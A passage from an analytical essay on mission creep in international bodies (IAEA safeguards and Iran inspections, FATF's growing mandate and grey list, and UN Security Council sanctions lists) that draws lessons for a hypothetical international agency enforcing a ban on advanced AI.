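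However, Rockwood's quotation of paragraph 2 omits a phrase that Carlson and colleagues include. Safeguards must apply "in accordance with the terms of the Agreement", and those terms limit routine inspections to agreed points and require consultation before a special inspection. The agreement therefore gives the IAEA a broad duty but limited means of carrying it out. Analysts may study satellite pictures of any country with a comprehensive agreement, since that requires no entry, but inspectors may not enter any laboratory they choose. Rockwood accepts this limit and uses it to explain why states needed an Additional Protocol.

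Some critics argued more narrowly that the agency may follow up signs of hidden activity but may not go looking for them. The rules on special inspections give this view some support, because they mention only information from the state and from routine inspections. But the Board had confirmed in the early 1990s that the agency could use all the relevant information it had. Rockwood adds that inspectors are unlikely to find signs of hidden activity if they never look for them.

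The critics also argued that the Board's decisions of 1991 to 1993 set no general rule, because some concerned single countries and others were only chairman's summaries. Rockwood answers that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board had often used such summaries, even to find a country in non-compliance. In September 1992 the General Conference called on all members to cooperate with the Board's decisions to strengthen safeguards. That call is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decisions applied to only a few countries.

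Past practice supports the critics more than the text does. For twenty years the agency did not search for undeclared material outside the sites it knew about, which Rockwood calls a practical choice with no legal significance. She is probably right about the law, but states that signed agreements in the 1970s had good reason to expect lighter inspections than they later received. Likewise, if an AI ban agency's charter covered all advanced AI development but the agency began by checking only registered data centres, it could later search for unregistered ones without an amendment.

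Critics also pointed out that nobody can prove a negative. Blix had conceded in 1995 that no system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Rockwood answers that a search can still justify high confidence, as it did in Iraq in 2003, when inspectors found no sign of a revived weapons programme and were right. But if a negative cannot be proved, a search for hidden activity has no natural end. Inspectors can always justify one more visit, so rules or budgets have to set the limit.

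Russia had a stronger case on approval. The Board only took note of integrated safeguards in 2002 and of the director-general's report on the state-level concept in 2013, and Rockwood herself explains that taking note implies neither approval nor disapproval. But the General Conference had passed resolutions since 2006 urging the secretariat to use state-level approaches, and Russia had supported the earlier reforms. Member states had encouraged the general direction without formally approving the scheme, so it is a borderline case of mission creep.

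The worry about subjective judgment was also reasonable, because officials who tailor inspections must decide which countries need more of them. But INFCIRC/153 has always allowed the agency to treat states differently. Paragraph 81 requires it to consider the quality of a state's own accounting system and the characteristics of its fuel cycle when deciding how many routine inspections to carry out.

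The dispute ended in a compromise that let the secretariat keep the concept but gave critics written limits they could cite later. In August 2014 Director-General Yukiya Amano issued a longer document on the concept. He gave assurances that it created no new rights or obligations, that the secretariat would stay within each state's agreement, and that it would not use the concept to obtain Additional Protocol access from states that had not accepted the Protocol. The Board took note of the document in September, again without formally approving it, and the General Conference welcomed the assurances. Six years later Carlson and colleagues still regarded the move from facilities to whole states as incomplete.

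### Limits from consent and money

The Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it. In 2023, 136 of the 181 states with a comprehensive agreement in force also had a Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other 45 did not, 26 years after the Board approved the model text. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows, for example, that the Board approved Algeria's Protocol in 2004 and that Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

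Others object on principle. Brazil opposes making the Protocol the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, while South Africa wants every state to join but agrees that joining is voluntary. Refusal limits what inspectors can find out. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports the agency's view that it can offer credible assurance about hidden activities only where both a safeguards agreement and a Protocol are in force. The agency therefore has a duty it can't fully perform in the 45 states without a Protocol.

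Tight budgets also limited the agency. When money was short, it usually cut inspections in the nuclear-weapon states first, according to Carlson and colleagues. In 2023 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field across 189 states, an average of about 74 days per state. The secretariat still gained discretion despite a flat budget, and it wanted to choose where to inspect partly because money was short. If governments underfunded an AI ban agency, it might likewise carry out fewer inspections and rely more on its officials' judgment about whom to inspect.

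### Iran since June 2025

Iran has drastically reduced inspections without formally leaving any agreement. It never ratified the Additional Protocol but applied it provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006 and again from January 2016. It stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, after almost three years of American sanctions.

That month Iran also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. The original rule required governments to submit designs about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and the current one requires them as soon as a government decides to build. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) maintains that the current rule still binds Iran, but the agency has not been able to make Iran obey it.

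On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its comprehensive agreement because Iran had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

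Inspections partly recovered after Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Director-General Rafael Grossi told the Board that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had spared (IAEA (2025)). The next day the Board asked him for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and on its compliance with Security Council resolutions that had come back into force that autumn. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day, so inspectors were about to have less access just as the Board had asked for more reporting.

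New American and Israeli attacks stopped inspections again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA reported that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but that inspectors had recently entered only the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran still had or where it was. Just before the first attacks, it had estimated the stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms. That would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

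Little had changed by the agency's report of 13 November 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but no other facility, and that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Checking declared material was the agency's job before 1991, and it could no longer do even that in Iran. Grossi encouraged Iran to let inspectors return gradually.

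The United States, Britain, France and Germany blame Iran for the deadlock, citing Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents access to the bombed sites (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). Russia and China side with Iran, and the three governments told the Board that inspections could fully resume only after the fighting had ended and Iran had guarantees against further attacks (Vesti Kavkaza, *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*).

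Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said his government would decide on each inspection request separately. He claimed a legal right to suspend safeguards altogether, which Iran had not yet used, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Najafi also asked whether attackers could use what inspectors learned. Even if nobody has done so, the question matters for any inspectorate, because an agency with no forces of its own could still collect information that helps its members use military force.

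The Board also decided whether and when to report Iran to the Security Council. After its finding of June 2025, it put off doing so three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*, then reported Iran on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action unlikely.

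### What grew and who wanted it

Safeguards also came to last longer. States first agreed to the NPT for 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote. Comprehensive safeguards agreements last as long as a state belongs to the treaty, so the extension also removed a possible end date for inspections.

| Change | What grew | Who started it | Did states consent? | Was it reversed? |
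|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreements, from 1972 | Targets: all nuclear material in peaceful use | States that negotiated the NPT | Yes, each by treaty | No, though a state may leave the NPT |
| Checks for completeness, 1991–93 | Use of existing powers | Member states, after the shock of Iraq | Yes, by decisions of the Board and General Conference | No, despite the challenge of 2012–14 |
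| Extension of the NPT, 1995 | Duration | NPT members, led by the nuclear powers | Yes, without a vote | No |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Powers: information and access | The Board, after Iraq; the secretariat proposed the measures | Yes, state by state | By Iran, in 2006 and 2021 |
| State-level concept, from 2005 | The secretariat's discretion | Secretariat | Encouraged, but never formally approved | No, but states obtained written limits |

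The order of events mostly supports the view that states control their organizations. Member states demanded completeness before the secretariat designed Programme 93+2, and the secretariat sought their consent for new access. The state-level concept better fits theories that staff drive expansion, since officials developed it from their own practice and planned to extend it to every country with a comprehensive agreement before governments examined it closely. Niskanen's theory that bureaucrats seek bigger budgets explains little of this, because the safeguards budget stayed flat while the concept spread.

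The evidence on whether the expansion can be reversed is mixed. The critics of 2012 did not undo any of the earlier changes for the membership as a whole. But Iran twice stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and North Korea refused an inspection that the Board had called essential. Both countries faced isolation and sanctions as a result, so an ordinary state might find it much harder to escape the same expansion.

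The agency's own power to punish has hardly changed since 1957. Under its founding statute it can end its nuclear assistance, ask for the return of supplied material and report a violator to the Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions or authorize force.

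## The Financial Action Task Force: from drug money to a permanent mandate

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering, which means disguising the origin of criminal money so that its owners can spend it. FATF has no treaty, no inspectors with a right of entry and no power to fine anyone. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2019) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Even so, more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow FATF's rules, most of them without having had a vote on them. States could refuse the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but FATF can make refusing its rules very expensive, so its history is a better test of whether a body's coercive power can grow along with its mandate.

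### From drug money to virtual assets

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. The UN had estimated the proceeds of drug trafficking in 1987 at $300 billion, and many countries had no law against laundering them. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an official history, the leaders wanted the task force to study laundering techniques, review what governments were already doing and propose further measures. It had 16 members and was due to finish in 1990.

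That year it issued 40 recommendations on criminal law, banking rules and cooperation between countries. It was a temporary study group, but instead of disbanding, it gained the power to monitor its members within two years. In 1991 the members reported on their own progress, and in September France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to let experts from other member countries examine them.

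The 1990 recommendations dealt mainly with drug money. In 1996 FATF asked countries to outlaw the laundering of money from other serious crimes too, and let each country decide which crimes to include. It also required banks to report suspicious transactions. Nineteen members already had such a rule by 1994, so FATF was making that existing practice a standard for everyone.

The largest change to FATF's mandate followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 6 October the G7 finance ministers asked FATF for special recommendations on terrorist financing, and it adopted eight at a meeting in Washington at the end of the month. In September the UN Security Council had already ordered all states to suppress terrorist financing, so FATF was filling in the details of an existing duty.

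Laundering rules concern where money came from, while terrorist financing rules concern how somebody will use it. The money may be honest wages or gifts to charity, and the sums can be small. FATF estimates that the terrorists spent $500,000 on planning the September 11 attacks. Banks have to watch ordinary customers more closely to find such payments, so adding terrorist financing to FATF's mandate exposed more innocent people to surveillance. In 2003 FATF extended many of the banks' duties to casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals, lawyers and accountants.

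FATF rewrote all its recommendations in 2012. It added serious tax crimes to the list of offences whose proceeds countries must pursue, and it took on proliferation financing, the funding of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. At first, its rule on proliferation only required countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the Security Council had named, chiefly over Iran and North Korea. By 2019 FATF was arguing that its wider measures against terrorist financing should apply to proliferation too, and in 2020 it told countries to assess the risk that people would evade the sanctions.

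FATF took longer to cover virtual assets, such as bitcoin. It studied them in 2014 and issued guidance on the exchanges where people swap them for ordinary money. In March 2018 the G20, a larger group of major economies, encouraged FATF to review its standards, and FATF amended them that October. In June 2019 it issued detailed rules, along with guidance it had discussed with the industry (FATF 2019). Many governments have been slow to apply the rules. In April 2025 only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions assessed were "largely compliant" with them, according to Reuters' *Global financial crime watchdog calls for action on crypto risks* (2025).

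FATF was still adding topics in 2026. In February it agreed to publish a report on stablecoins, virtual assets designed to hold a steady value (FATF (2026)), and in June it planned another on financial platforms that run without a central company (FATF (2026)). Ministers made fraud a priority in April (*Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2026). In October the members approved a report on scam compounds, where criminal groups force captives to defraud strangers (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). FATF's rules already covered the proceeds of fraud, so these steps changed its priorities more than its mandate.

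The 2019 mandate makes such shifts easy. FATF may respond to new threats that the Security Council, the G20 or "the FATF itself" identifies. Its members may also agree to give it any new task within the mandate, if it can contribute something that other organizations don't. An AI ban agency with a similar clause could move from monitoring chips to monitoring research without a new treaty, although its members would still have to agree.

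### How FATF lost its end date

For thirty years FATF had a sunset clause. In May 2004 its members renewed the mandate for a record eight years. According to BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004), they cited the addition of terrorist financing in 2001 and the need for stability. Members were thus using an earlier expansion of FATF's subject matter to justify a longer mandate. Another fixed term began in 2012 and was due to end in 2020.

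On 12 April 2019 ministers made the mandate open-ended. FATF's president, Marshall Billingslea, who was also a senior US Treasury official, told them in a speech that FATF had evolved from a temporary forum into a continuing commitment, so it made sense to drop the fixed term (FATF, 2019). By that reasoning, any temporary body that lasts long enough should become permanent. Ministers also pointed to the problem itself, saying that money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons are enduring threats.

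Ministers insisted on closer supervision than Billingslea had proposed, choosing to meet every two years instead of every four. They had last set FATF's priorities in 2012, so this increased their oversight.

The loss of the end date still weakened each government's control. FATF's Plenary, the assembly of its members, decides by consensus. If ministers also decide by consensus, a single government could once have ended FATF by refusing to renew it, or demanded a narrower mandate in return for renewal. Under that rule, a single government can now block FATF's closure, which is the ratchet from the two-state example.

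No government ever used the old veto to end FATF, but the renewals made members review its work. In 2004, for instance, they stressed that it should focus on the issues that mattered, and allowed for a mid-term review. Under the open-ended mandate, ministers may still review its terms, and the Plenary still approves the budget. Voluntary contributions from some members make up 34 percent of that budget (FATF (2025)), so a few of those governments could reduce FATF's work by giving less.

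### How FATF reaches countries that never joined

FATF has 40 members, including two regional organizations. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that have adopted its standards. Poorer countries can comment on drafts and attend meetings through these bodies, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, but the full members approve the standards.

FATF and the regional bodies enforce the standards through peer evaluation. A team of experts from other countries studies a country's laws, visits its officials, and rates its compliance with each of the 40 recommendations. Since 2013, teams have also rated performance on 11 outcomes, such as whether the country identifies and disrupts laundering in practice. Other countries comment on the draft report before the Plenary or the regional body approves it.

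A poor result can lead to a further review. Under the criteria in force in 2019, FATF could review a country further if, for example, it fell short on 20 of the 40 recommendations or evaluators rated its effectiveness low on six of the 11 outcomes. FATF could also review a country that stayed out of its regional body or refused to let evaluators publish their results promptly, so a government could not avoid review by refusing to take part. In 2024 FATF changed the criteria to concentrate on rich countries, large financial centres and its own members.

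FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Countries on the grey list have agreed to a plan to fix them. FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on transactions with countries on the blacklist and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in February 2026. Two joined and two left in June, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and four left in October, leaving 18. None of the 18 is a full member of FATF, but members have been on the list before, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. The blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

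Neither list has legal force. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' duties come from American law, and that a grey listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer linked to the country. But a bank that misses a laundering scheme may face a large fine, and it may earn very little from customers in a small listed economy. Many banks therefore delay payments, raise charges or close accounts. Because private firms impose these penalties to protect themselves, the listed country has no single authority to appeal to or bargain with.

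FATF first publicly listed jurisdictions in 2000, when it named 23. It had removed them all by 2007, when it set up the present system. By February 2019 it had named 69 under that system, and 44 of them had made the required reforms and come off the list. Some might have reformed anyway, but the response to a separate exercise in 2015 and 2016 suggests that FATF's attention prompts governments to act. After it examined the terrorist financing laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions, 96 countries passed new ones.

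FATF began to rate how well countries' laws worked in practice because it found that many governments had treated its standards as a formality. In 2026 its president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 percent of the effectiveness ratings for the world's least developed countries were still low.

#### Côte d'Ivoire and Russia

Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process in two years. On 25 October 2024 FATF put it on the grey list for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions. The government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. It tightened its supervision of banks, improved access to company ownership information, and increased prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing. On 19 June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and allowed a visit to check that the reforms were working. It removed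 the country on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

Côte d'Ivoire formally consented to each step, but by the time it agreed to the plan, its banks and borrowers already had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. It also had little say in the rules, because it belonged to the West African regional body but not to FATF itself. Consent from a country in that position shows much less than consent from the G7 governments that founded FATF.

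Russia's experience was more political. FATF put it on the first list in 2000, admitted it as a member in 2003 and had a Russian president in 2013–14. On 24 February 2023, exactly a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other members suspended it, using a body for fighting financial crime to penalize the invasion. Ukraine had asked them to put Russia on the blacklist, but they did not. Decisions need consensus, so countries friendlier to Russia could block that harsher step.

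### What a listing costs

Estimates of the economic damage differ widely. In a 2021 IMF paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences on capital flows to control for.

Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in 2016, using records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The study found little evidence of an effect on trade.

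Both results could be right, because a few large investors can account for much of a country's capital inflow but very few of its payments. Neither firmly proves that listing caused the loss, since FATF lists countries with weak institutions and investors may be leaving because of those weaknesses. Capital flows to small economies also swing sharply from year to year, so the 7.6 percent average is a poor guide to what any one country will lose. The cost is probably real and sometimes large, which is enough to make governments act before they know its exact size.

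### Recommendation 8 and non-profit organizations

FATF's rule on non-profit organizations shows how expanding a mandate can harm people nobody meant to target. In October 2001, FATF made eight recommendations, including that countries review their laws on these organizations, which it called "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. That recommendation became Recommendation 8 in the 2012 revision.

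FATF adopted the rule seven weeks after the attacks, without systematic evidence of how often terrorists used charities. Staff of the US commission that investigated the attacks did later conclude that al-Qaeda had raised money through Islamic charities, sometimes with the help of corrupt employees. But these cases involved a tiny part of a sector that includes village schools, hospitals and human rights groups, and the 2001 wording cast suspicion on all of it.

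Governments could now present restrictions on their critics as compliance with an international standard. In Uganda, the authorities froze the bank accounts of several civil society groups shortly before the January 2021 election, citing suspected terrorist financing. One of the groups, the Uganda National NGO Forum, had been preparing to observe the vote. The authorities unfroze the accounts after the election. In December 2020, Türkiye passed a law whose title refers to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also allowed the interior ministry to suspend staff and board members of non-profits who faced terrorism charges. Turkish prosecutors have often brought such charges against government critics.

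Both governments had restricted their opponents before, so FATF's standard may have given them an excuse more than a motive. The excuse still matters if it makes foreign governments slower to object. The standard also made banks more cautious. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, two-thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported problems with financial services, such as delayed transfers.

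FATF has revised its approach several times. In 2016 it dropped the claim that non-profits are particularly vulnerable, and told countries to concentrate on those that face a real risk. In 2021 it acknowledged that governments had misapplied its standards to target non-profits unduly. In 2023 it rewrote Recommendation 8 to require focused and proportionate measures that don't disrupt legitimate work. In June 2026 it added a humanitarian exception to its rule on freezing terrorists' assets, according to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Підсумки пленарного засідання FATF, 17-19 червня 2026 року* (2026).

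These changes did much more to fix the standard than to undo the damage. A government can no longer honestly claim that FATF wants it to regulate every charity, and evaluators can now criticize rules that are too broad. But the first major correction took fifteen years, and FATF can't repeal a national law. When it grey-listed Türkiye in 2021, it urged the government not to disrupt legitimate non-profits. It removed Türkiye from the list in 2024 while the 2020 law was still in force.

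The restrictions were hardest to reverse in national law. FATF's members could correct the international rule with one decision, but each restrictive law had to be repealed separately, often by the government that benefited from it. Similarly, if states passed surveillance laws to implement an AI ban, those laws could remain in force after the agency had narrowed its own requirements.

### Who wanted the growth

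FATF wrote its first recommendations before it created a formal secretariat in 1992 (FATF). According to its official history, the original staff numbered three. Rumsey, in *FATF faces growing pains*, a trade report from about 2004, says the staff had just doubled to 10. FATF therefore expanded from drug money to serious crime, and then to terrorist financing, with a staff of about 10 or fewer.

Most of the hiring came after states had added the tasks, as the state-control account predicts. The secretariat had 50 staff by 2019 and about 70 a few years later, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* (2023). In its report for the year to June 2024, FATF reported 68 staff, including eight on loan from governments, and a budget of €14.3 million. The counts may treat staff on loan differently, but the order of events is clear. Niskanen's view that large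 bureaucracies drive expansion explains little about FATF's early growth.

The record of who proposed each step also points mainly to governments:

| Expansion | What grew | Who started it | Did states consent? | Was it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer evaluation, 1991 | Powers over members | Members | Yes | No |
| Serious crimes, 1996 | Subject matter | Members | Yes | No |
| Public listing, 2000 | Powers over non-members | Members | Members did; listed countries had little choice | No; a new system replaced the first list |
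| Terrorist financing, 2001 | Subject matter | G7 finance ministers, after a shock | Yes | Only in part, through changes to Recommendation 8 |
| Proliferation financing, 2012 | Subject matter | FATF's experts, following Security Council sanctions | Yes | No; FATF added duties in 2020 |
| Virtual assets, 2018–19 | Subject matter and targets | FATF's experts, with G20 support | Yes | No |
| Open-ended mandate, 2019 | Duration | FATF's American president | Yes | No |

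None of these expansions was mission creep by the definition used here, because members approved every one. The secretariat also has little formal independence. It takes instructions from FATF's president, who is usually an official from a member government.

However, a small secretariat doesn't prove that elected leaders were in charge. By 2019, about 700 delegates attended each round of FATF meetings and worked through some 180 papers. Many were specialists in financial crime from finance ministries, central banks and police forces. They did much of the work that a large secretariat does elsewhere, and between 2012 and 2019 ministers did not meet to set new priorities for them.

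These specialists could widen a mandate in the way Barnett and Finnemore describe, by coming to see new problems as part of their job. FATF's steps on proliferation and virtual assets fit that pattern. In both cases its experts studied a new threat, wrote guidance about it and later turned the guidance into standards worded as if they were binding. Their governments approved the standards, but the idea of expanding may have come from the experts' own work.

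Limiting an AI ban agency's staff would therefore do little to contain it if national officials wrote its rules and private firms punished those who broke them. Chip makers and cloud companies could play the part that banks play for FATF. If they refused to supply any country on the agency's list, an agency with a few dozen employees and no inspectors could put severe pressure on governments that had never joined it.

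## Security Council sanctions committees: from one regime to a worldwide list

Unlike FATF's lists, which name countries and have no legal force, the UN Security Council's sanctions lists name people, companies and organizations, and every UN member is legally required to enforce them. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, even when these conflict with their other treaty obligations. The Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), each of which can veto a decision, and ten members that serve two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, so nine governments can create new obligations for all 193 UN members if no permanent member objects. Most sets of sanctions have their own committee, on which all 15 Council members sit.

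### From the Taliban to suspects anywhere

In the 1990s the Council often imposed sanctions on whole economies. Its embargo on Iraq, which ran alongside UN weapons inspections, caused so much suffering that Switzerland, Germany and Sweden organized meetings on how to aim sanctions at particular people instead. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) traces the Council's lists of individuals to this humanitarian reform and quotes a senior UN official as saying that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials assumed the targets would be political figures, not private citizens.

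In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, was living in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, who ruled most of the country. In Resolution 1267 of 15 October 1999, the Security Council ordered states to freeze Taliban funds and turn away Taliban aircraft until the Taliban handed bin Laden over. The committee that supervised these measures, known as the 1267 committee, named its first individual, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, in April 2000. That December the Council extended the sanctions to bin Laden and al-Qaeda for twelve months.

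By January 2002 an American-led invasion had driven the Taliban from power, so the Council could no longer pressure a Taliban government into surrendering bin Laden. It kept the sanctions anyway. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2017) describes in *Der lange Schatten des Notstands* how Resolution 1390 turned a means of obtaining one man's surrender into a permanent measure against terrorism. The committee could now list people linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban anywhere in the world, even if they had never been to Afghanistan. The resolution also removed the twelve-month limit. The Council promised to review the measures after a year, but the resolution provided only for continuing or improving them.

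On 17 June 2011 the Council split the list in two and gave the Taliban entries to a separate committee (United Nations, 2024). It hoped this would help the Afghan government negotiate with the Taliban. On 17 December 2015 it widened the remaining list to cover members and supporters of ISIL (also known as Islamic State or Da'esh).

The 1267 committee is still adding names, and its latest notice of a new entry dates from March 2026 (UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026)). In February the Council's president had to forward an expert report because the committee had no chair (according to the title of UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026)). The sanctions continued anyway because nobody has to renew them.

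### How a name goes on the list and comes off

A government proposes a name to the committee. Members decide by consensus, so the name goes on the list unless one of them objects in time. Under the 2015 rules, UN staff then publish a summary of the reasons and have three working days to notify the person's country of citizenship and the country where the person is thought to live (Charity and Security Network). All states must freeze the person's money and property, refuse them entry, and stop anyone from supplying them with weapons. States may release enough money for basic needs such as food and rent.

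A listing doesn't require a criminal conviction. In the early years, according to Kreuder-Sonnen, governments could list people with little evidence beyond their own word. At first the committee didn't tell the people it listed. When it later began to notify them, it did so after the sanctions had taken effect and gave no reasons.

Getting off the list was much harder. Until 2002 there was no procedure for it. From then on, a listed person had to persuade their own government, or the government of the country where they lived, to take up the case with the state that had proposed the listing. That state could stop the request without explaining why. If the request reached the committee, removal needed consensus, so any one of the 15 members could keep the person on the list.

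As with the veto in the two-state example, the consensus rule let any one member block a removal as well as a listing. A person could therefore stay listed even if the other 14 governments thought the listing was a mistake.

The case of a Belgian couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, shows how little control a state had over a listing it had started. The committee listed them in January 2003 after Belgium supplied information about them. In February 2005 a Brussels court ordered the Belgian government to ask for their removal, and later that year the criminal case against them collapsed. Belgium made the request, but the committee did not remove them until July 2009, more than four years after the court order.

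The permanent members had reasons to like this system. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the Bush administration wanted to give its own blacklists worldwide effect without revealing secret intelligence. China used the list against Uyghur separatist groups, and Russia used it against Chechen rebels. These uses did not require an ambitious secretariat. The UN Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights were among the system's early critics, so on this question senior UN officials wanted less coercive power than the strongest states did.

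### Rules for every state: Resolutions 1373 and 1540

The Council gained a different power over governments while the 1267 committee was extending its reach over individuals. On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the September 11 attacks, it adopted Resolution 1373 without a public debate. The resolution required all states to make support for terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds, tighten their borders and share intelligence. It left each government to decide whose assets to freeze rather than creating a UN list of suspects, and a new Counter-Terrorism Committee monitored governments' progress.

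The Council had previously responded to particular situations, such as an invasion or a civil war, but it was now writing general rules with no end date, as a legislature does. States had been free to choose which treaties to join, and only a minority had ratified the 1999 convention on terrorist financing, but the Council made some of the convention's main provisions binding on every state. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) reports that several international lawyers thought the Council had exceeded its powers, while the permanent members maintained that the Charter allowed it.

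The United States wrote most of the resolution, with some British help, and based it largely on American law, so it had to change few of its own laws. The burden was greater elsewhere, and some governments of smaller developing countries used the new laws against their domestic opponents, much as others later used FATF's rule on charities. Few diplomats objected at the time. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" asked Andrés Franco, deputy ambassador of Colombia, which then had a seat on the Council.

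In 2004 the Council used the same method in Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. This time the Council held an open debate, and many states protested. Brazil, India and Pakistan were among those who argued that the Charter did not make the Council a lawmaker, and that it should not both write rules and enforce them. They obtained a few changes in wording. The Council then adopted the resolution unanimously, with Brazil and Pakistan, both members that year, voting for it.

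The Council gave the 1540 committee two years to monitor the new duties and has extended its mandate several times, most recently until 2032. In 2014 it imposed further general duties to stop people from travelling to fight for groups such as ISIL. By then, according to Kreuder-Sonnen, hardly anyone outside universities objected. The Council added rules on border security and information sharing in 2017.

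| Expansion | What grew | Who started it | Did states consent? | Was it reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373, 2001 | Power to make general rules | United States, after a shock | The Council did; other states had no vote | No |
| Resolution 1390, 2002 | Targets and duration | United States, after a shock | The Council did; other states had no vote | In part, through later rights of review |
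| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Subject matter | United States and other permanent members | The Council did, over objections from other states | No |
| Addition of ISIL, 2015 | Targets | Council members, led by the United States and Russia | The Council did; other states had no vote | No |

Each of these steps followed a formal vote, so none was mission creep. But few states had to consent. States outside the Council in 2001 could not decline Resolution 1373, whereas IAEA members could decline the Additional Protocol. An AI ban agency could expand in the same way if its charter let a small council bind all members.

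### Courts force the Council to offer a remedy

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in the European Union, did most to change the 1267 system. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. He sued, but in 2005 the EU's lower court dismissed his case, reasoning that duties under the UN Charter came first.

Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups objected early, and from 2005 a group of smaller European and other states also pressed for fair procedures. In December 2006 the Council created a focal point, an office in the UN Secretariat that accepted requests for removal directly from listed people, who no longer needed a government's support to apply. But the focal point only forwarded requests, and any committee member could still block a removal. In 2007 Dick Marty, a Swiss politician investigating the lists for the Council of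 Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the sanctions a civil death penalty.

On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled in Kadi's favour, holding that the EU regulation violated his rights to be heard and to have a court review his case. The court reviewed only the regulation, which carried out a Security Council resolution that the court could not cancel. It gave the EU three months to fix the problem before the regulation lapsed in Kadi's case. France and Britain, which were EU members and permanent members of the Security Council, now risked being unable to obey both the court and the Council. Governments also worried that other countries would stop enforcing the lists if Europe did.

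The EU gave Kadi a short account of its reasons and put him back on its own list, and he sued again. In December 2009, while that case was pending, the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer for people on the 1267 list. The Ombudsperson could meet petitioners, collect information and make a recommendation, but any committee member could still block a removal.

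#### The Ahmed ruling in Britain

On 27 January 2010 the UK Supreme Court decided a case brought by Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others whose assets the Treasury had frozen. British ministers had implemented both Resolution 1373 and the 1267 list through executive orders, without a vote in Parliament. They relied on a 1946 act that let them do whatever was necessary or expedient to carry out Council decisions.

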